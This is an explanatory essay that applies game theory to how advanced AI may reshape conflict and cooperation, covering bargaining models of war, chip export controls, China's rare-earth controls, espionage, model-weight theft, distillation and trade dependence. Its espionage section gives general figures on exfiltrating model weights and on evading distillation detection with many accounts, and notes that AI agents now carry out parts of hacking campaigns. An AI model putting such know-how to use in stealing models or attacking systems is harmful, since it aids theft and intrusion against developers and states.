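# How AI could change the moves available in strategic conflict and cooperation

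## What a move is, and what happens when one is added

Strategic conflict and cooperation cover all dealings between states, firms, armed groups and other actors whose results depend on one another's choices. These actors trade, spy, impose sanctions, threaten, attack, try to influence each other's publics and sign agreements. Technology has changed their options before. Nuclear weapons, for example, altered what great powers could threaten and so what they could bargain for. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do much of the planning, analysis and technical work that people now do, may change the options again. It might make existing options easier to use, so that an operation that takes a thousand specialists today might take ten. It might also add new options, such as attacks by large numbers of small robots, agreements enforced by cryptography or machines, and covert influence over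 very large audiences.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, provides the tools for thinking about this. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to apply it to war and diplomacy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance, and argued that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Two sides that want different things nearly always share an interest in avoiding the outcomes worst for both. He thought pure conflict arises only in a war of complete extermination.

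### The vocabulary

A game describes a strategic situation by specifying who makes the decisions (the players), what each player can do and when, what each knows at the time, and how each values the outcomes. A move, or action, is something a player can choose to do, even if it never does. The action space is all the moves open to a player at a given point. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every situation the player might face. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, not only money.

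An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In an example from game theorist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two players choose at the same time whether to be friendly or aggressive toward each other. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
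| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A player who switches alone drops from 50 to 40 if both were friendly, and from 20 to 0 if both were aggressive. So both pairs of choices are equilibria, although one is much worse for both players. The payoffs don't determine which one they reach. Myerson, following Schelling, explains this by custom, history, leadership or anything else that leads both players to expect the same equilibrium. So even if we know which moves AI adds to a game, we often won't know what the players will do with them.

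When players move one after another, they can make threats. A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out when the moment came. The ordinary definition of equilibrium is too lax here, because it allows equilibria in which the target gives in to an empty threat and so never tests it. Game theorists therefore use a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that nobody expects to reach. By that standard, a one-off threat does not work between rational players if carrying it out would hurt the threatener.

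Real people don't always behave as the theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A research agenda on AI and conflict from the Effective Altruism Foundation notes that people typically refuse unfair splits even though they lose money by doing so, which amounts to carrying out a threat that is empty according to the theory. Schelling acknowledged this limit. He assumed rational players because the assumption is productive, and left it to later judgement whether the results are a good approximation of behaviour or a caricature.

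### New moves, new prices, new information

AI can alter a game in three ways. It can add a move, which creates a new branch in the game. It can change the payoffs from an existing move without changing the branches. Or it can give a player new information about what others are doing, which lets the player's strategy depend on their actions. For example, a player can follow the plan "we disarm for as long as you do" only if it can see whether the other side is disarming.

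*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists three abilities that machine intelligence may change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and modelling other agents. Changes to the first two would mostly add new moves, while changes to the third would affect what agents know about each other.

The line between a new move and a cheaper one is not sharp. An operation that costs more than it could ever bring in is formally part of the action space, but no sensible player will use it, so a hundredfold fall in its cost has much the same effect as inventing it. The distinction still matters for evidence, because someone who claims that AI adds a move has to show that the move works at all, while someone who claims that AI makes a move cheaper has to compare it with how people do it now.

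### How an extra move can hurt its owner

Having more options can leave a player worse off when others can see those options and respond to them. A person deciding alone doesn't face this risk, since they can ignore any option they don't like.

Suppose B runs a data centre, a building full of computers for training and running AI, and can open it to inspection by A or refuse. If B opens it, both sides are reassured and each gets a payoff of 2. If B refuses, each gets 1, so B opens it.

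Now suppose A has one more move. During the inspection, it can copy B's software or plant something in B's machines, which gives A 3 and B 0. Once inside, A will exploit the visit because it prefers 3 to 2. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspection because it prefers 1 to 0. A then gets 1 instead of the 2 it got before, even though it never uses the new move.

A's loss comes from B's belief that A has the new tool. If the tool were perfectly secret, B would open the doors and A would collect 3. A can also suffer the same loss without ever building the tool. If B thinks there is a probability q that A has it, opening is worth 2(1 − q) to B on average, and B refuses once q passes one half, unless A can prove that it doesn't have the tool. Because AI capabilities are hard to observe from outside, this second case may turn out to be more common.

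A would gain by giving up the extra move or by attaching a penalty to it. If A posts a bond and loses 1.5 whenever it abuses an inspection, exploiting brings 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than 2. B can then open again, and A gets 2 without losing any of the bond. Any penalty above 1 is enough, provided somebody can detect the abuse and collect the penalty. Repetition can also deter abuse. If the inspection recurs every year and a single abuse would end it for good, A chooses between 2 every year and 3 once followed by 1 every year after. A then has no reason to abuse the inspection if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

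### Why rational states fight

War is the largest move in international politics, and the standard model of it comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two sides would fight when both know in advance that they will lose something by it. They could agree beforehand to whatever the war would settle and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal, not just why war looked attractive to one of them.

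Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any peaceful share above 50, and B will accept any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, and these divisions are the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from 100p − c<sub>A</sub> to 100p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war, so its width is the sum of those costs.

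Nobody in this example fights, but the option of fighting sets the terms. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7, the whole range would shift up by 10. A move can affect the outcome even if nobody makes it, so counting how often actors use a new weapon understates its effect.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he regards as strong: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but the parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Clifton describes a variant in which two countries that trust the same war simulator give the territory to whichever side wins a simulated war. But the loser still has an army and may refuse to accept the result. If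 B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a real war would be worth 30 to it. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate explanation of war and belong with the commitment problems discussed below.

#### A cheaper attack

Suppose a new AI-guided weapon cuts A's cost of war from 10 to 2 and changes nothing else. War is now worth 58 to A, and the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 58–70. Lowering the cost of war cannot eliminate the range as long as fighting still costs either side something, so it does not by itself make war rational.

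It can still do harm. A division of 55 to 45 kept the peace under the old costs but no longer does, so B has to concede at least 3 more. The risk also grows when the sides are unsure about each other. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, only B knows the figure, and A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 60 + z, B fights whenever its cost is below z, which happens with probability z/20. A larger demand gives A a bigger share if B accepts but makes war more likely, and A's best choice is z = 10 − c<sub>A</sub>/2. With a cost of 10, A demands 65 and runs a 25% risk of war. With a cost of 2, it demands 69 and runs a 45% risk. These percentages depend on the distribution assumed for B's cost, but Fearon proves more generally that the risk of war is above zero once A's cost is small enough. B cannot remove the risk by announcing its cost, because it would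 want A to think the cost is low whatever the true figure.

Uncertainty about strength has a similar effect. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, then A holds out for 70 and B for 50, and they cannot both get what they want from a prize of 100. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI to make such disagreements more likely, because there is no obvious way to estimate a chance of victory from a benchmark score. He is writing about war between humanity and AI systems, but two states that both rely on untried AI weapons would face much the same difficulty.

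It is unclear how much disagreements about strength come from private information. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's toughness that their own side was less likely to win. He thought the limits of human reasoning might explain these disagreements better.

#### An advantage in striking first

A weapon that gives an advantage to the side that attacks first is more dangerous than one that is only cheap. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does, with costs back at 10 each. A deal must give A at least 75 − 10 = 65 to keep it from attacking, but no more than 50 + 10 = 60 to keep B from attacking, so no deal can do both. There are still deals that both sides prefer to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to one. This happens when the gap between the two probabilities, here worth 25, exceeds the sum of the costs, here 20.

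Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition made the inspection deal work, but it does not help here, because whoever is shot cannot respond in a later round. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of moving first, he found nobody reasoning that war had to come whatever the diplomats settled. First-strike advantages more plausibly narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which aggravates other causes of war.

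#### A promise that A cannot keep

In a commitment problem, two sides fail to make a deal they would both like because one of them would later have reason to break it. The gunslingers face one version of this problem, and another arises when power is shifting.

Suppose that A's chance of winning in the first example will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9 because A is ahead in some military technology, and that the sides will divide the territory only after the rise. War will then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to A, so A will accept nothing less and B will get at most 20. B can expect 30 from fighting now, so it fights.

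Both sides lose by this. War now is worth only 50 to A, so A would gladly promise B 35 later and keep 65 for itself. But B knows that A will by then be able to get 80 by force, and nothing binds A to its promise. B therefore fights now, even though neither side has misjudged the other. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an attack.

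Could A not pay B at once, while B is still strong? Sometimes it can. Fearon's fuller model has the sides divide a fresh prize in every period, with each period's payoff worth a fraction δ of the one before. A can hand B the whole of the first period's prize, and that is the most it can do. B still attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war as a share of one period's prize. With chances of 0.6 and 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, B attacks whenever δ is above roughly 0.68. A B that cares much about the future cannot be bought off with the present.

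The rising side could avoid war by limiting its own growth, and Fearon points out that it can have good reason to do so. If A could reliably stop its growth at a 0.75 chance of winning, the later bargaining range would run from 65 to 85, and a division of 68 to 32 would be better for both sides than immediate war. A would gain by having less power, as in the inspection example but on a larger scale. Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in capability are worse than steady growth, because gradual shifts let the two sides keep renegotiating. The same argument applies to the worry that a state might attack a rival's AI projects before they mature.

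### Threats, promises and tied hands

Schelling studied what he called strategic moves, which are steps a player takes to change what others expect it to do, and therefore how they act.

A threat is a pledge to hurt the other side if it does something you oppose. Suppose A can seize a small island from B. If A leaves it alone, both get 0. If A seizes it and B yields, A gains 5 and B loses 5. If B fights, both lose 10. B would like to threaten war, but A can see that B would rather lose 5 than 10, so A takes the island.

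B can fix this by making it worse for itself to yield. If it stations a garrison there or stakes its national honour on the place, its payoff from yielding falls by 8 to −13. Fighting gives it −10, so its threat to fight is credible. A stays away and B keeps its 0, which leaves B 5 better off than before. This is a strategic commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own future options so that others change their behaviour. Schelling calls the garrison type a trip wire, and mentions that B could also hand the decision to retaliate to whoever has the strongest resolve. Years later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he traced the idea to his time in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book on game theory but had not read the book itself.

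A promise is a commitment to do something the other side wants, even though the promiser will later be tempted not to. It needs the same support as a threat. In the inspection example, the bond let B believe A's promise not to exploit the visit.

A threat also contains a promise to spare the enemy if it complies. Schelling observes that the prospect of massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy expects that promise to be kept. He concludes that a state that becomes too good at surprise attack may provoke the other side into striking first, since the other side can no longer count on being spared. In his second example of extra capability hurting its owner, a state that prepares to fight limited wars may weaken its threat of all-out retaliation, because others can see that it now has a milder option.

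Tying one's hands is also risky. The garrison deters A because A sees it before deciding. If A has already committed itself to taking the island, and neither side learns of the other's commitment in time, both end at −10. A conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to, might prevent this. Schelling also noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. The target has to understand the threat and be able to change course, which may not be true of an automated system that acts on fixed instructions.

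### When a move is really available

In the examples so far, A was assumed to have a weapon or a way to abuse an inspection. Establishing whether a real technology gives A such a move takes four tests.

A move is feasible only if the whole operation can be carried out. A robot finding its target in a trial does not show that ten thousand robots could reach theirs through weather, jamming and defences.

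A move is a practical option only if the actor can pay for it and withstand the other side's response, such as retaliation or lost trade. It also has to compare well with older ways of achieving the same end, since a new weapon that does what a missile does at twice the price adds little to anyone's action space.

A move is something an actor chooses, so the actor must be able to start it, aim it, limit it and call it off. This control matters for bargaining as well as for safety. A threat includes a promise to stop the attack if the target complies. If the actor cannot keep that promise, the target has no reason to give in.

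The last test depends on the move's purpose. Sabotage and covert influence have to stay secret, at least until they have worked. Threats and promises have to be believed, so the other side usually has to be able to see and check something. A capability may meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Fearon gives the example of Japan, whose military strength helped it in the war of 1904 but was of very little use in the negotiations beforehand. Japan's leaders knew their forces were better than Russia thought, and most historians think they would have accepted a compromise if Russia had done so too. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

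## Sanctions, espionage and trade, and what AI changes in them

States have long withheld goods from one another, spied and traded, and AI changes how they do all three. Advanced chips and trained models are also now among the goods that states most want to deny to one another, steal or buy.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI's effects on relations between states into three pathways: how states project force, which resources their power rests on, and how well they understand their rivals. Sanctions and trade mainly affect resources, and espionage mainly affects understanding. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues wrote the paper at OpenAI, which sells AI, after interviewing senior American security officials and a few economists.

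The interviewees' answers are hard to reconcile. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought the military effects would depend mostly on how well organisations absorb AI. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, stressed being first and quickly turning AI into real advances. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, described discoveries coming from new places all over the world. If Fitch is right, denying chips to a rival could matter a great deal, whereas Thompson's account implies that leverage will spread to states that have little today. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome.

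### How sanctions are supposed to work

An economic sanction is a cut in trade, finance or technology, or the threat of one, meant to change what the target does or limit what it can do. A sanction meant to change behaviour is a form of coercion through economic loss.

Suppose A wants B to give up a weapons programme that is worth 20 to B. Under sanctions, B loses 3 a year and A loses 1. If B expects the sanctions to last ten years, it would lose 30 by holding out, so it does better to concede. If it expects A to tire of its own losses after five years, it would lose only 15, so it holds out. B also has to believe that A will lift the sanctions if it concedes. When B expects ten years of sanctions otherwise, it concedes only if it thinks the chance of A lifting them is above two thirds. If smuggling halves B's annual loss, B loses only 15 over ten years and the sanctions fail.

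Researchers have long disagreed about how often sanctions work. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about 35%. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could count as a success even if military pressure had also played a part.

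The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, or about 4% of all the cases. He found that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight the target had never made the concession, six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a political decision, and three were too unclear to judge. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether they help. Both can be right, since sanctions may often add useful pressure but rarely be enough alone.

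Both counts probably also miss some successes. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner argued that many targets give in when threatened, so the sanctions that states actually impose fall mostly on stubborn targets.

AI could make sanctions cheaper to run and more precise. Much of the work is tracing who owns a company through layers of other companies and comparing shipping papers with customs records. Software that reads these records in bulk would let a government target individual firms instead of a whole economy, and respond within days when a new front company appears. But the target can also use AI to set up front companies and write plausible paperwork for them. The outcome in the example above depends on B's annual loss after evasion, and there is little evidence yet on whether AI helps the enforcer or the evader more.

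### Export controls on AI chips

AI chips are processors that do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. These controls are a sanction meant to limit China's future capability. They can succeed even if China concedes nothing, as long as it ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had.

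In the bargaining model, export controls are a way to deal with a shift in power. In the earlier example, A could avert war by limiting its own growth. Export controls let B impose that limit. But this risks giving A a grievance, and perhaps its own reason to fight soon, before the controls weaken it. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941, within months of losing its supply of American oil.

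#### The rules in late 2026

The United States has loosened one part of the controls and tightened another. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, changed how it reviews applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions. The change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest line. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

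The tightening came on 19 November 2026 and concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a tiny number next to the clusters that train leading models.

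Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that under the rule, a supplier must assume it needs a licence if a data centre will not or cannot say who its customers are. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will move on to China. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau has yet to explain how it will judge the applications.

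#### What has been shipped

The number of chips licensed for export is a poor guide to the number delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, who had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In July an official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October, and in November said it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

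That permission had to come from Beijing. China wants its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers, and according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026), it also worries that the American chips contain hidden vulnerabilities because they have to pass through US territory. As in the inspection problem, the buyer's suspicion that the seller could tamper with the chips is enough to prevent a sale that both might want, even if nobody has tampered with them.

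#### How the controls leak

For several years, the widest gap in US chip export controls was that Chinese companies could rent time on advanced chips abroad, which was legal or appeared to be. A 2023 rule barred the export of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out time on them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that such rentals were always unlawful, which many of the companies involved probably did not expect.

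Smuggling is the other known route. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes several large Chinese clusters that contain smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Industry insiders say the total is far too small for China's needs. The Journal's sources also accuse Megaspeed, a company that built data centres in Southeast Asia, of arranging to send billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress behind closed doors on 1 December. A Democratic congressman who attended told reporters that Huang had acknowledged that some American chips were diverted, without saying that they were Nvidia's.

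Chinese companies are now looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. They could also try renting small amounts from many unconnected operators. This would probably help them more with running models than with training them, because the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, and chips scattered among separate sites are hard to use for training a large model.

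#### Whether denial works

The controls have hurt Chinese AI developers. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three of the main ones, told the Journal that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released a model in July. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful chips, plans to produce around 750,000 of its latest chip this year. That is far fewer than Chinese companies want, partly because separate controls limit Huawei's access to chip-making machinery.

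DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and if that works, it will weaken the case that Chinese developers need Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should stay reliant on American technology. Supporters of the US export controls answer that Xi Jinping decided on self-sufficiency anyway, so sales would only help China in the meantime. The evidence best fits the view that the controls have delayed China by some years, rather than stopping it or failing, though nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without them.

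How much a delay matters depends on whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, which Pruet and colleagues list as unknown. If AI improves smoothly with more computing power, the controls give a modest lead, and the side behind has little reason to do anything drastic. If capability jumps at some threshold, the controls may give a decisive lead, but the side behind then has much more reason to attack first.

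The US government has also used access to the chips to bargain with China. President Trump opened H200 sales in December 2025 after meeting Xi, and his administration closed the rental route days before the two met again in November 2026. A sanction can only coerce if the sender will lift it on getting what it wants, but it has to stay in place to deny China the chips. Chinese companies that have seen the rules loosen and tighten within a year can't count on getting American chips, which pushes them towards Huawei even when sales are allowed.

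### China's reply in rare earths

China can reply in kind because it dominates rare earths, a group of 17 elements that go into magnets for cars, planes and weapons. It refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven of the 17 elements. Within weeks carmakers had to pause production at some plants, according to Jackson's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (2025). In October 2025 China announced a much wider set of controls that would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value.

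Trump responded by threatening 100% tariffs, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept its April ones. The United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down. Hufbauer and his colleagues might well have counted this as a success. Pape might have excluded it as a trade dispute, although the American concession concerned security rules as well as tariffs.

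The truce now depends on short extensions. China's pause on the October controls lasts until 10 January 2027, and its pause on a separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States lasts until 27 January. A ban on exports for American military use remains in force, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China didn't specify what would trigger the countermeasures or what they would be, so it can back down easily, which also makes the threat weaker.

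Rare-earth controls cause harm within weeks, because factories hold small stocks, while chip controls take years. Rare-earth controls are therefore more useful for coercion in a crisis. But using them gives every customer a reason to find another supplier, and AI may speed up the search. Pruet and colleagues cite work that uses AI to make rare-earth production more efficient and to discover substitute materials. They compare it with the Haber-Bosch process, which made Germany less vulnerable to blockade by letting it make explosives with less imported saltpetre.

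### Espionage

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its holder is trying to protect. In AI, stealing secrets, stealing model weights and copying a model's behaviour differ in what the taker gets and how a victim can stop it, but people often confuse them.

Secrets are plans, designs and methods, such as the layout of a chip or the procedure for training a model, and whoever takes them still has to build the chip or train the model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with companies in China. Ding already had access to the material, so he didn't need sophisticated software to take it.

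It is often hard to tell whether a theft took place. Nvidia's Huang testified that he had left his phone and other devices in a room with a Chinese executive who, according to American officials, had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. He also said he had no reason to believe that anything was done or taken (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

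A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model on their own chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that rate stretches the transfer to about three months, which gives a defender far more time to notice it. Documented thefts of weights are much harder to find than documented thefts of secrets. The best-known case is a leak from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers and somebody posted it online. A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

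Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires only accounts, not a break-in, and it produces an imitation rather than the original. It can work very well. In its *DeepSeek-R1* report of January 2025, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own large model. One of these smaller models scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by trial and error scored 47%.

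OpenAI claimed that same month to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both claims come from companies describing their rivals' conduct. Anthropic's figures illustrate why distillation is hard to stop. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so the developer has to detect that thousands of accounts are connected. It can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material to train on, but honest customers then lose it too.

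Distillation weakens chip controls because the copier gets some of the benefit of computing that somebody else paid for. Stealing weights weakens them less, because the thief still needs chips to run the model for many users.

#### What AI adds to spying

AI can translate and sort intercepted material that no agency has the staff to read, and AI agents can now carry out parts of a hacking campaign. AI may also uncover secrets without anyone stealing them. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which concern the physical world. A model might guess social secrets from public behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues she worried that enemies could find US forces from patterns in how they operate.

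A capable enough researcher can rediscover a technological secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, the method behind secure internet connections, and kept it secret, but outsiders published the same idea a few years later. AI could shorten such head starts. It could also make new secrets harder to detect, since a discovery made inside a small data centre may show no outward sign.

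#### When better spying calms a rivalry

Pruet and colleagues note that weak knowledge of a rival can feed fears that lead a state to strike first. This is one reason arms control treaties include transparency measures. But better knowledge can also embolden an attacker or expose a weakness. A small extension of the earlier example shows when each effect is stronger.

Suppose A is working on an AI project. If it succeeds, A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and B can get at most 20 in a later settlement. If it fails, the chance stays at 0.6 and B can get up to 50. War now is worth 30 to B. If B puts the probability of success at q, waiting is worth at most 20q + 50(1 − q), so B attacks when q is above two thirds.

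If B has a perfect spy, it attacks when the spy reports success and waits when the spy reports failure. If B had put q at 0.8, it would have attacked without the spy, so the spy creates a 20% chance of peace. If B had put q at 0.5, it would have waited, so the spy creates a 50% chance of war. Better spying therefore makes war less likely when a rival would otherwise have attacked, and more likely when it would otherwise have waited.

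The same condition helps resolve a disagreement in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays on the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, and warns that a state may feel compelled to strike if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Kreps's argument is strongest where the truth is less alarming than the rumours. Karl Mueller adds that decisions depend on what leaders believe, so even a mistaken report of a breakthrough could start a war.

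The example assumes that A can't respond. If A knows that B is watching, it can slow the project and let B's spies confirm the slowdown, so espionage partly serves as verification.

### Trade and mutual dependence

Two states are mutually dependent when both would lose if trade between them stopped. War usually stops trade, so dependence makes war worse for both and widens the range of peaceful bargains. It also gives leverage to whichever side would lose less.

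In the first territorial dispute, A wins with probability 0.6 and fighting costs it 10, so it insists on a share above 50. If war would also cost A 15 in lost trade, its total cost rises to 25 and it will accept any share above 35. A's dependence on trade makes a peaceful settlement easier to reach, but A will probably get a smaller share. Dependence doesn't remove commitment problems, so trading partners can still go to war, as they did in Europe in 1914.

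Automation could undo part of this. If A's own robots and AI systems can make most of what it used to buy from B, the trade loss might fall from 15 to 3, and A's total cost of war to 13. Suppose, as before, that only B knows its own cost of war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. When A's cost was 25, its best choice was to demand 60 and run no risk of war. With a cost of 13, its best choice is to demand 63.5 and accept a 17.5% risk. Similarly, a country that can automate call centre and factory work done by foreign workers loses less by breaking with the countries that supplied them.

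In the near term, AI seems more likely to shift countries' dependence on each other from labour and finished goods to a few materials and machines than to end it. Automation needs chips, electricity, minerals and machinery, and no country makes all of these at home. Chinese developers became dependent on Nvidia because they were building AI, and American chip and weapons makers need gallium, of which China produces 99% of the world's primary supply. This shift could be worse for stability, since a government can cut off one critical supply far more easily than a large number of ordinary trades.

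Governments can now use access to computing power as a side payment, which is something one party gives another outside the main dispute to make a deal acceptable. Computing suits this purpose because a government can divide it finely and deliver it in instalments. The United States presumes approval for most chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. It has also approved chips worth an estimated $1 billion for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to a letter from a Democratic congressman and senator reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The United States can also threaten to restrict this access. The bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules may face import restrictions or a worse export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

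Unlike soybeans, however, chips supplied to a rival as part of a deal make it more powerful in the next negotiation. Renting out computing power reduces this problem because the owner can see who is using it and switch it off. Once a chip is delivered, the seller loses that control unless the chip's makers have built in some means of remote checking. The November rule treats large-scale renting much like shipping the chips. That makes sense if the aim is to deny the rival computing power, but it gives up the leverage of providing access that the United States could withdraw at any time.

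The table compares the moves as they stand today.

| Move | Cost to the actor | Speed | Attribution | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions and export controls** | Lost sales, enforcement and retaliation | Weeks if the target has small stocks, years if the aim is future capability | Open, though evasion is hidden | Easy to lift, but the target keeps any substitutes it has developed |
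| **Espionage** | Usually far below the cost of developing the same thing, plus the risk of exposure | Hours to copy a file, often years to place a person | Hidden, and disputed when it comes to light | None, since nobody can take back copied information |
| **Trade and access to computing** | Low or negative, unless it strengthens a rival | Immediate for rented computing, years to build up dependence | Open, though the final user may be hidden | High for rented computing, low for chips already delivered |

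## Cyber attacks carried out by AI agents

A cyber operation is any use of software to enter or interfere with someone else's computer systems without permission. Spying takes information and leaves the systems running. Disruption stops them for a time, for example by locking a hospital's records. Destruction does lasting damage to data or machinery, as when Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. An intruder who can copy a file can often change or delete it too, so spying can easily turn into an attack.

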